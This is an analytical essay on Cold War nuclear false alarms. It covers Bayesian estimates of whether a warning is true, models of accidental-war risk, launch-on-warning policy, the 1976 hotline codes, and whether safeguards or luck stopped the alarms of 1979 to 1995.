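Suppose that on the crisis day a satellite reports an attack, but a radar that should have detected the missiles by now shows nothing. The radar's negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 divided by 0.99, or about 1 to 20. It lowers the odds of an attack from 1.7 to 1 to about 0.09 to 1, and the probability from 63 percent to about 8 percent. If the radar could not yet have detected the missiles, as in Petrov's first minutes, its negative result would leave the probability at 63 percent. Petrov had better evidence, which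 was that only five missiles had appeared. This counts against an attack in the same way as a negative result from a radar that should have detected something.

If the radar also reports an attack, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95. The probability that the warning is true then rises to 99.4 percent in a crisis, but only to about 4 percent in a calm year.

The assumption that a second sensor will agree with 1 percent of false alarms is fairly pessimistic. Two sensors that fail independently will agree much less often. If each has a certain number of false alarms a year, the number of accidental coincidences is approximately:

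> 2 × (first sensor's false alarms a year) × (second sensor's false alarms a year) × (window, as a fraction of a year)

The factor of 2 is needed because either sensor can give the first alarm. If each sensor gives two false alarms a year, both will give one within half an hour of each other about once in 2,200 years. A government that acts only when both sensors detect an attack will miss more real attacks, since the chance that both detect one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. But it will get about four thousand times fewer false alarms than with one sensor.

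*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's thesis in operations research, makes a similar calculation for the American system. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year from satellites and radars combined, and calculated how often a second would begin within 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlapped for the three minutes Marsh thought a launch would take. This would happen once in about 19,500 years for ICBM warnings, and once in 58,400 years for SLBM warnings, where the window is nine minutes. Under a rule that accepted a single sensor, Marsh put the shortest expected wait at one year.

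Astronomers have used the same arithmetic to design an alert system for exploding stars. Scholberg's *SNEWS* describes a network of underground detectors that watches for neutrinos, particles that reach Earth before the star's light does. The designers would accept one false alert a century. If each detector has a false alarm once a week and the network requires two to agree within ten seconds, any given pair will agree by chance about once in 580 years. But four detectors form six pairs, which shortens the interval to just under a century, so the designers would need either a lower rate per detector or agreement among three. They were also looking for faults that might set off several detectors at once, which this calculation leaves out.

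### When one fault misleads both sensors

These very long intervals hold only if the sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose that one in a hundred of a sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also causes a false alarm on the second sensor. At two false alarms a year, both sensors will then give a false alarm together about once in 50 years instead of once in 2,200. Fixing the sensors' other faults will barely change that figure.

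In the extreme case, the second display always repeats the first. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that a warning is true during a crisis stays at 63 percent instead of rising to 99.4 percent. The matching screens in the first minute of the November 1979 alarm were this kind of evidence, so more of them would not have raised the probability that the warning was true.

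Silence from the second sensor can lose its value as evidence in the same way. If a broken link causes the silence, the probability in a crisis that the warning is true does not fall to 8 percent. An enemy might also attack the second sensor first. If that happened in half of all attacks, the chance of silence during an attack would rise from 5 percent to about 53 percent, and the probability in a crisis would fall only to about 48 percent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst deciding whether to raise an alarm, and allows for both independent and correlated signals. In missile warning, however, nobody knows how correlated the signals are until a shared fault appears.

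### Fewer misses mean more false alarms

A more sensitive setting detects more attacks but also produces more false alarms, because some sunlit clouds look as bright as a missile. The table shows how this tradeoff affects the chance that an alarm is true at three settings of an imaginary sensor. The middle row is the worked example, and the detection and false-alarm figures in all three rows are invented.

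| Setting | Attacks detected | False alarms a year | Alarm true, calm year | Alarm true, crisis day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 20 | 0.005% | 15% |
| Middle | 95% | 2 | 0.05% | 63% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.2 | 0.4% | 94% |

The sensitive setting misses one attack in a hundred, but even on a crisis day most of its alarms are false. The strict setting's alarms are credible, but it misses one attack in five. Which setting is better depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds.

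### How sure is sure enough to act?

Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *F* the harm done by acting on a false alarm, and *M* the additional harm from failing to act in a real attack. Acting carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back carries *p* × *M*. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

> *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Starting bomber engines uses fuel and disrupts some sleep, while losing the bombers on the ground could deprive a country of much of its deterrent. If *M* is 10,000 times *F*, the threshold for starting the engines is 0.01 percent, and even the calm-year alarm, with a 0.05 percent chance of being true, exceeds it. By this measure, SAC's habit of starting engines on ambiguous data was reasonable, although nearly all such alarms would be false.

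For a missile launch, *F* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. *M* includes only what a prompt launch would save, mainly the missiles in their silos, because a launch does not stop the warheads already on their way. A country with submarines at sea could still retaliate without those missiles, which makes *M* smaller. If *F* is 100 times *M*, the threshold is 99 percent. The crisis alarm from one sensor is 63 percent likely to be true, well below the threshold. When two sensors agree, the likelihood is 99.4 percent, just above it, but if a tenth of false alarms came from a shared fault, the likelihood would be only 94 percent. Nobody has measured how many false alarms come from shared faults, so a leader could be deciding whether to start a nuclear war based on an unmeasured number.

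The same rule can test whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a launch. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses such a test, based on the prior probability and the chances of detection and false alarm. If a launch requires a 99 percent probability of attack, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 billion at the calm-year base rate. Two fully independent sensors like those in the example provide a ratio of about 69 million, which makes an attack about 80 percent likely, so on these assumptions agreement between two sensors in a calm year could not justify a launch.

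### What a crisis changes

A crisis makes a real attack more likely, so officers are right to take an alarm more seriously, but they may take it more seriously than the change in risk warrants. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's description of how NORAD combined its evidence. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. During a tense period, one false alarm from the satellites or radars could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

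Intelligence belongs in the calculation as part of the odds of attack before the warning. In the worked example, going from a calm day to a crisis day multiplies those odds by 3,650, more than the radar's agreement does. But the crisis day's 1 percent risk of nuclear attack is extreme, since a month of such days would carry a 26 percent risk. A milder crisis that made attack ten times as likely as usual would raise the probability that the alarm is true from 0.05 percent to only 0.5 percent. Under the rule Blair describes, that crisis could still have counted as much as a second sensor.

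Officers can also count tension twice. It first raises their estimate of the chance of an attack. Then, because they expect a missile, they may read an unclear track as one and count that reading as fresh evidence. A crisis may also produce more odd detections, because both sides move forces and reposition sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the probability that a warning on the crisis day was true would be about 15 percent instead of 63.

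The procedures also required less evidence in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues, again citing Blair, report that one sensor was then enough for high confidence, and that NORAD would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack. A real attacker might well begin by blinding the sensors, but the rule meant that an ordinary satellite failure during a crisis could have counted as confirmation of an attack, just as a radar track would.

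### Models built on NORAD's false-alarm data

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from the record of false alarms. They relied on NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh reproduces. Missile Display Conferences about possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. There were two higher-level Threat Assessment Conferences in each year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the other four years.

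These numbers are uncertain. Odom counted three Threat Assessment calls by June 1978, one more than NORAD's total for the whole year. Marsh writes that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. That cannot be right, because a radar reported a missile track in October 1979 and the missiles in March 1980 were real.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) focused on crises in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They argued that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers probably expected to be forced to adopt it. They concluded that under this policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

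The result depends on whether officers can resolve an alarm before the time to decide runs out. Barrett and colleagues (2013), who adopted much of this approach, assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. An alarm then outlasts the available time with probability *e*^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time to resolve an alarm. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. With their most likely decision times under launch on warning, the formula gives very different probabilities for different missiles.

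| Apparent attack | Decision time | Chance that the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs toward the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| ICBMs toward Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| SLBMs toward the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| SLBMs toward Russia | Practically none | Practically 100% |

NORAD averaged about 143 possible-threat conferences a year, or about 12 in a 30-day crisis. If each had only a 6 percent chance of lasting longer than the decision time, there would be about an even chance that at least one did, which is similar to the figure from Wallace and colleagues.

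But an unresolved alarm does not necessarily lead to war. Marsh had already objected to an earlier model in which Sennott and Crissey counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed automatic retaliation if officers took too long to resolve one. NORAD did not use "false alarm" that way, and a president could decline to launch. Barrett and colleagues add that the 1986 article did not estimate how likely a crisis was. The article's 50 percent figure is best read as the chance of a very dangerous moment, given a long crisis and a launch-on-warning policy.

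Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing steps. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. For a war to start, a false indication of attack must reach the level of a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader must decide to launch. The tree adds up several routes to this outcome, in calm periods and in crises, including a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. For example, the yearly chance of a crisis ranged from 0 to 6 percent, with 2 percent the most likely value, and a crisis lasted 13 to 30 days.

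| | Leaders might launch in calm periods | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Average yearly probability of war** | 2% | 1% |
| **Median** | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| **90% range** | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range in the first column is 350 times the bottom. A few combinations of pessimistic inputs raise the average well above the median. Ordinary false alarms contributed far more to the risk than terrorism did.

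### The guesses inside the models

The weakest input to Barrett and colleagues' estimate is the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages 50 percent. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russia did not launch, and their formula gives an average of about 33 percent. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the nuclear briefcase that day, and if he is right, the calm-period figure is not based on any actual case.

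The same formula weakens the link between false alarms and risk. For an event that has never happened in *n* opportunities, it gives an average probability of 1 in *n* + 2. Suppose a country had 32 serious false alarms in 37 years and none reached a Missile Attack Conference. The chance that the next one would is 1 in 34, or about 2.5 percent a year at that rate of alarms. With only 16 alarms, the chance for each would be 1 in 18, or about 2.4 percent a year. Halving the number of alarms hardly lowers the estimated annual risk, because a country with fewer alarms has also had fewer chances to show that it can handle one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this effect. This part of the model therefore mostly reflects how many years have passed without the event.

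Going 37 years without an accidental nuclear war puts only a loose limit on the yearly risk of one. Barrett and colleagues calculate that, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, it rules out only a risk above 8 percent a year. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without such a war would still be about 47 percent.

Other estimates are similar. Barrett and colleagues cite the engineer Martin Hellman's figure of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) puts the expected probability over 66 years, including war from crises and from conventional fighting, above 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and all three estimates start from the same few Cold War events. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic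 Perspective* (Tegmark 2015) reports guesses from above 1 percent a year down to 0.01 percent.

Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method could expose overlooked paths to nuclear war, but that a detailed analysis of deterrence needs much more research. Nobody can test a president's decisions thousands of times, as engineers can test a reactor's valves and pumps.

Barrett and colleagues also ask readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. Some of the trends follow directly from their assumptions. They find that lowering both countries' alert levels half the time halves the risk, but they had assumed that no launch could follow a false alarm during those periods. The submarine result is more informative. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent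 a year, because officers would have more time to resolve an alarm. The exact figures depend on all the guesses about leaders, but the direction of the change does not.

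## What to do while a warning is unresolved

An officer who cannot yet tell whether a warning is real still has to decide what to do in the minutes that remain. The officer needs to be more certain before taking steps that are harder to reverse.

### Six responses, from a telephone call to a launch

The table lists the main American responses, starting with the easiest to reverse. The last column is a rough judgment of what Soviet intelligence could have noticed.

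| Response | How to reverse it | What the other side might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the sensor sites for more data | Nothing to reverse | Nothing |
| Convene a conference | End the call | Probably nothing |
| Start bomber engines | Shut them down | Activity at the bases |
| Launch a command aircraft | Land it | A takeoff and extra radio traffic |
| Launch the bombers | Recall them by radio, then refuel them and rest the crews | Many aircraft leaving at once |
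| Fire missiles | Impossible | An attack |

Asking for more data takes time and attention. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" on June 3, 1980, after the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. They asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack while still looking for the source of the stray numbers. They thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, but questioned whether anyone could write one for every scenario.

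Launching the bombers is harder to reverse than starting their engines. Crews who take off on a warning turn back unless they receive a coded order to attack, so the takeoff does not start a war. But they return tired and short of fuel, and for some hours the force is less ready for a real attack than it was before the alarm.

### Brown's case for readying the bombers

On June 13, 1980, ten days after the faulty chip had sent SAC's crews to their aircraft, Brown suggested to Carter how to answer questions about the incident. He began with the 1950s and 1960s, when SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* explains that leaders feared an attack would otherwise destroy the bombers before they could take off. It also notes numerous accidents in those years. Two of the worst, crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered plutonium.

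Brown argued that by 1980 the warning system was good enough for the bombers to wait on the ground. But a bomber on the ground survives only if its crew reacts at once, so SAC had to raise its readiness on "any missile warning indication," even if the warning later looked implausible. He pointed out that starting engines was much less than SAC had done every day 15 to 20 years earlier.

The argument is sound for starting the engines, because doing so has so little downside. But the Joint Chiefs had already narrowed the rule. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, they ordered commanders on June 12 and again on June 27 not to raise readiness or move forces on processed threat data unless data directly from the sensors confirmed it. SAC's duty officer could make this check very quickly, and it would probably have kept the crews in their quarters on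 June 3.

### The aircraft that took off after the all-clear

On June 3, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, called Blue Eagle, took off as a protective measure after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In 2012 the National Security Archive wrote that the reasons for the launch "remain mysterious," but Hart and Goldwater had already explained that preparing the aircraft for takeoff was a normal part of any Threat Assessment Conference. The Pentagon's duty officer had convened one to close the incident, and this led to the takeoff.

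The procedure tied Blue Eagle's takeoff to the level of the conference, and nobody stopped the crew when the conference resolved the warning. According to the Pacific Command history, the command then canceled the emergency launch, but the aircraft stayed up for a routine airborne alert. When the fault returned on June 6, Blue Eagle remained on the ground.

A command aircraft over the Pacific did no harm that night, but the same mismatch between the assessment and what forces were doing would be much more dangerous with bombers. Each protective measure needs its own cancellation order, which must reach everyone who received the alarm. According to a Pentagon fact sheet from that June, NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions.

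### When the other side sees the preparations

Brown's argument covers only the drawbacks for the United States. Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, warned that mistaken preparations could cause the Soviet Union to launch a real attack. In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and start a "chain reaction." An unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The National Security Archive notes that Brown did not address this problem when he explained the alarms to Carter.

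Precautions taken by one side can look to the other like preparations for an attack. Suppose that American bombers start their engines on a false alarm, Soviet intelligence notices, and Soviet commanders raise their own readiness. American analysts would then detect real Soviet preparations. Under the rule that Blair attributed to NORAD, such intelligence counted as much as a warning from a satellite or a radar, so the response to a false alarm could have produced evidence that seemed to confirm it.

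There is no public evidence that the Soviets noticed and responded to American precautions during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Both alarms were short and neither came during a military crisis, so the Soviets had little time to react. In a crisis lasting days, both sides would already be watching each other's bases closely, and a normally low-risk precaution could become quite dangerous.

### Brezhnev's message and the American reply

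According to Secretary of State Vance (1979), Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a complaint from Brezhnev to Carter on November 13, 1979, four days after the alarm. Some American records give the 14th. Brezhnev wrote of "extreme anxiety" and said that such errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent." He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time. He wrote that the world could be at the edge of a precipice without the president's knowledge.

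Brezhnev had identified a real tradeoff. A president who joins the call early has more time to think, but has to consider data that duty officers may dismiss a minute later. The American procedure favored waiting, and in November the conference took less than six minutes to resolve the warning.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the opening of a propaganda campaign, because the Soviet news agency TASS was now making the same points in public. NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, and Odom feared that a scare about American computers would turn opinion against the deployment. He wanted a sharp reply, and Pentagon officials thought a milder White House draft was much too soft.

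Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, at first saw no reason to reply to Brezhnev. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" next to that argument in Odom's memo. In a November 16 memo published by the National Security Archive, Shulman told Vance that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He asked whether Americans wouldn't worry if a Soviet false alarm had sent up a dozen planes. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and asked why the United States had to be "so gratuitously snotty." In his own draft, he called Brezhnev's concern understandable, said that the press accounts were incomplete, and agreed that such errors should not happen.

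Shulman lost, partly because Vance approved the sharper version by mistake and, although he reportedly disliked it, did not want to reopen the matter. Meanwhile, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) briefed the NATO allies before Moscow could raise the incident with them.

On December 4, a State Department official gave the reply to a Soviet diplomat in Washington. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered two weeks later that they had raised a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

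Odom and Shulman could both have been right, since the Soviets had an obvious interest in the NATO decision and good reason to dislike false alarms about their missiles. The reply reflected only the first motive. Brezhnev's main facts were fairly accurate, since NORAD had launched fighters and, as far as the public record shows, nobody had told Carter during the alarm. A plain account of the alarm would have done the United States little harm and might have made the next call easier. Seven months later, Dobrynin asked Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, about the June alarms, and Muskie assured him that human judgment prevented any danger of war.

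### The six coded messages of 1976

Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union could already ask each other about a warning in progress. It required each side to notify the other at once if unidentified objects on its warning systems created a risk of nuclear war, according to a summary by PNND, an international network of legislators. A protocol of September 1976, in effect from March 1977, shortened those notices to a code word and a number for the hotline, the teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The protocol was apparently secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive.

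The text is attached to the Defense Department's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or other unexplained incident may have detonated a nuclear weapon |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please clarify urgently |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with missile warning systems or their communications; please clarify urgently |
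| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course and may leave the sender's territory |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants to avoid misreading the other side's actions; please clarify urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the sender wants to prevent a misreading of its own actions |

The codes saved time because they needed no translation. The Defense Department estimated that a text of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming government message had taken about ten minutes on average. If Soviet translators took as long, a question and its answer in ordinary text would have taken half an hour, the whole flight time of an ICBM. The answer to ATOM 222 still needed translation, because it had to contain whatever the other side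 knew about the objects.

Even an instant answer would be of limited use, because a government that had launched an attack would deny it. The answer helps most when the recipient can check it against sensor data, for example by comparing a stray missile's announced path with the radar track. The other side also learns from the question that its rival suspects an attack, and may take precautions of its own. The codes did not cover every alarm either. In November 1979, no warning sensor had detected an object, and the conference had rejected the warning by the time a message could have reached Moscow.

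The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers later gave the two countries a second channel, mostly for routine notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the centers have proved useful for preventing accidental escalation, though they acknowledge that the centers' contribution is hard to measure. Staff who exchange messages every day at least know that the line works and who is at the other end.

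### Why governments wanted the option to launch on warning

The most drastic response to an unresolved warning is to fire land-based missiles before the attack arrives. By 1970 American officials worried that large Soviet SS-9 missiles carrying several accurate warheads each could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, saw three options: a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or a move to missiles at sea. Launch on warning was the cheapest, but he called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

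Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how supporters of launch on warning reasoned. If the silos would be empty when Soviet warheads arrived, the warheads' accuracy would not matter, and a Soviet planner who merely suspected this would have much less reason to attack. Harold Brown wrote in 1970, before he was defense secretary, that the ability to launch in time would make a strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive." Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, added that it would spare a president from having to wait out the attack and respond with whatever was left.

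The deterrent effect does not require anyone to intend to launch. In 1975 Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted Moscow to be unsure whether the United States would launch under attack. A RAND report of the same year recommended developing the capability but not announcing it. The report did not treat the survival of the ICBMs as important enough to justify a commitment to launch. As defense secretary, Brown supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the American nuclear war plan, where it appeared on October 1, 1979. The Pentagon called it an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

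### The objections of Odom, Blair and Perry

Odom asked Brzezinski that autumn to have the option removed. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are ..." He also objected that the option targeted Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that its explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later, larger strike. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

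The National Security Archive points out that a few weeks later the satellites and radars helped expose the false attack of November 9. This weakens Odom's claim about the system as a whole, but less than it seems, because sensors that can show that nothing is happening may still not be reliable enough to justify an irreversible launch. A contractor's study from the 1970s called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal," which is true only if no shared cause makes both fail.

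Other Pentagon analysts doubted that the option was wise or even practical. A 1978 study for Brown accepted that it had deterrent value, but concluded that a president should not have to decide within minutes, even if he might be able to. A 1981 report found that if an attack began with submarine missiles, officers would have 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order, and that no combination of systems and procedures could make this possible. If Soviet planners had known this, the option would have deterred them less.

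Blair objected that the option, once in the war plan, weakened the older requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. A false warning is much more dangerous when missiles can be launched within minutes, and Blair and others wanted to take the Minutemen off that level of alert. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official at the time of the 1979 and 1980 alarms and later defense secretary, wanted to retire the land-based missiles altogether. Without missiles in known silos, a president would lose little by waiting, because submarines at sea would survive the attack.

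In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, Huessy, a defense consultant who supports the land-based missiles, replies that critics have exaggerated the danger. He relies on Hart and Goldwater's finding that no Missile Attack Conference had ever met. He adds that nobody he has spoken to in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knows of a president being asked to consider a launch during an alarm. He also says that the United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack and would almost always wait out the attack before responding, because the certainty of its response matters more than the speed.

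No public record contradicts Huessy on the first point, and it is good evidence that duty officers can stop false alarms they resolve quickly. Blair and Perry were worried about one that officers could not resolve in time. The second point partly undercuts the case for keeping the option to launch on warning. If American forces can always wait, a president gives up little by renouncing that option, and the remaining benefit of keeping it is an enemy's uncertainty about whether it would be used. That benefit looks fairly small for a country with submarines at sea, since an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face retaliation. Supporters can answer that depending on submarines alone is unwise because an enemy might someday learn to find them.

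### American and Russian policy

American presidents have mostly kept the option to launch on warning while denying that they depend on it. Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear planning said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. It also required bombers to be ready to launch on warning, because they could be recalled. George W. Bush criticized the high alert levels as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the missiles' posture.

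The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review similarly said that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, since its forces could withstand a first strike. But about 400 Minuteman missiles remain ready to fire within minutes of an order.

Russia is more open about the option. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a counterstrike that would follow once the warning system confirmed an attack. The nuclear doctrine Russia adopted in November 2024, like the 2020 version it replaced, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for possible nuclear use. It adds a second condition, a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Neither condition commits Russia to launch. The new one may require officers to judge a wider range of ambiguous tracks, although waiting for the border crossing gives them one more fact to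 check.

There is little public evidence that the United States or Russia changed its launch policy in 2025 or 2026. The expiry of New START in February 2026 removed limits on the number of deployed weapons, but the treaty had never restricted alert levels or launch on warning. Operating procedures are mostly secret, but *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which covers the chain of command, procedures and performance measures. A president would decide whether to launch or wait after those procedures, and public declarations leave both choices open.

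## Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Reviewers can agree on what happened during a false alarm and still disagree about how dangerous it was. Some conclude that the checks worked because nobody launched a missile. Others ask what would have had to be different for the alarm to lead to a launch, and whether anyone had ruled that out.

Here, a safeguard means something an organization arranged beforehand and can rely on again, such as a direct data link from a satellite to SAC, while luck means a helpful circumstance that nobody arranged, such as a quiet week in US-Soviet relations. To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask what stopped the alarm, how many barriers remained before a launch, and whether the same error happened again.

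### The case that the safeguards worked

Harold Brown made this case to Carter in the November 1979 report that Odom forwarded. His main conclusion was that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way." Test data had reached the live display and aircraft had taken off for no reason, technical mistakes that Brown said the Pentagon was correcting. The "higher order of concern" for him was whether people had stayed in control of the warning system and the nuclear forces, and on this point he found the alarm reassuring. Separate paths from the sensors had given officers the basis for a correct decision, and the design let people override the computers.

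Brown had a stake in this verdict, and he ended the report with points to stress if Congress, the press or allies asked questions. But he told Carter that the 427M computers still had bugs. After the alarms of May and June 1980, he wrote in a document published by the National Security Archive that he considered the situation "very serious." In another memo, which Time quotes, he nevertheless saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information, because he trusted the people who read the displays.

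Hart and Goldwater came to nearly the same view after Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon, and committee staff visited SAC. They wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. The electronics had produced false information, and people had evaluated it correctly. The senators expected more false alerts, but they endorsed the officers' ability to handle them.

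Later writers also support the view that the safeguards worked. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives much of the credit to satellites, which had the less noticed role of reassuring leaders that no attack was under way. Huessy considers claims that the false alarms nearly led to war "greatly exaggerated."

Organization theorists have a general version of the argument, called high reliability theory. It holds that some organizations can run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents by putting safety first, duplicating important equipment and checks, training constantly and learning from small errors. NORAD clearly had the duplicate checks, but it is much harder to show that it learned from its errors.

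### Perrow's accidents and Sagan's organizations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was far less optimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he identified two properties that make a system prone to disaster. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others so fast that people have little time to intervene. A system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that grows out of small failures, each harmless alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can fail or interact.

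The June 1980 alarms illustrate this last point. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that the circuits worked. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, Podvig observes that this check created a new point of failure. Without it, the faulty circuit would have had no zeros to turn into twos. According to Hart and Goldwater, technicians later audited more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires and found wiring errors.

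The November 1979 alarm fits the theory less well, because people had foreseen problems. NORAD officers had already asked for a separate test computer, and GAO had criticized the management of the 427M in September 1978. In its 1981 audit, GAO called the November and June failures "preventable." It was more pessimistic about false launch reports from radars like Mount Hebo, because no system can account for every exception.

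Tight coupling also describes only part of what happened. In November, NORAD's computers automatically sent the false warning to other command posts, and fighters were soon in the air. But launching missiles would still have required telephone calls, conferences and orders, which gave people time to object. Perrow's theory explains how a false warning spreads much better than it predicts an accidental launch. It is also hard to refute, because a supporter can count every accident as confirmation and every year without one as luck.

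Sagan tested both theories against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives. His conclusions were closer to Perrow's, but he was more interested in how organizations behave after an error. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings were symptoms of more serious problems in the design of the command system. Defense officials were reluctant to admit this, so they blamed a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof." Such explanations are attractive because an organization can replace a chip or retrain a technician without changing anything else.

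Hart and Goldwater's report offers some support for Sagan because it describes a poorly organized warning system. Four Air Force commands shared management of missile warning. SAC maintained the sensors, a second command ran the communications, a third operated the post in Cheyenne Mountain and a fourth developed new equipment. This arrangement resulted from cuts to air defense against bombers and pressure from Congress for smaller headquarters, although missile warning had become more important in the same years. The senators called it one of the "more disturbing conditions" they had found, but they saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms.

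### What stopped each alarm

| Alarm | What stopped it | Barriers left before a launch | Did the error return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 1979**, Mount Hebo radar track | No second radar confirmed it | Missile Attack Conference, president's decision | Uncertain; another radar had reported a falling object weeks earlier |
| **November 1979**, test data | Officers compared the screens with sensor data | The same two | Yes, in a similar form, twice in March 1980 |
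| **March 1980**, Soviet test launches | Further tracking narrowed the impact area | The same two | Not an error, and any new test could raise the same question |
| **June 3, 1980**, faulty circuit | Direct sensor data and NORAD's denials | The same two | Yes, on June 6 |
| **September 1983**, Soviet satellite | Petrov's judgment, then the lack of radar tracks | Warning headquarters, General Staff, Soviet leader | No known case |
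| **January 1995**, Norwegian rocket | The radar track led away from Russia | General Staff procedure, president's decision | No known case |

In five of the six cases, sensor data showed that the alarm was false. In 1983, one person reached that conclusion by reasoning before the data could confirm it, though the radars would have done so about ten minutes later. Brown therefore had better reason to praise the separate sensor paths than to praise human judgment, since the officers judged well largely because they had good evidence.

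It is harder to argue that people worked well as a safeguard on June 3, 1980. According to Podvig's reconstruction, NORAD said up to four times that there was no attack. The first denial came in a telephone call that only Hart and Goldwater mention. NORAD then gave an all-clear at 2:28 a.m., assessed the information as false at 2:40 and issued a formal "no" at 2:54. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer convened the Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way to close the incident, but Podvig finds that explanation "way too generous" and sees no good reason for the conference.

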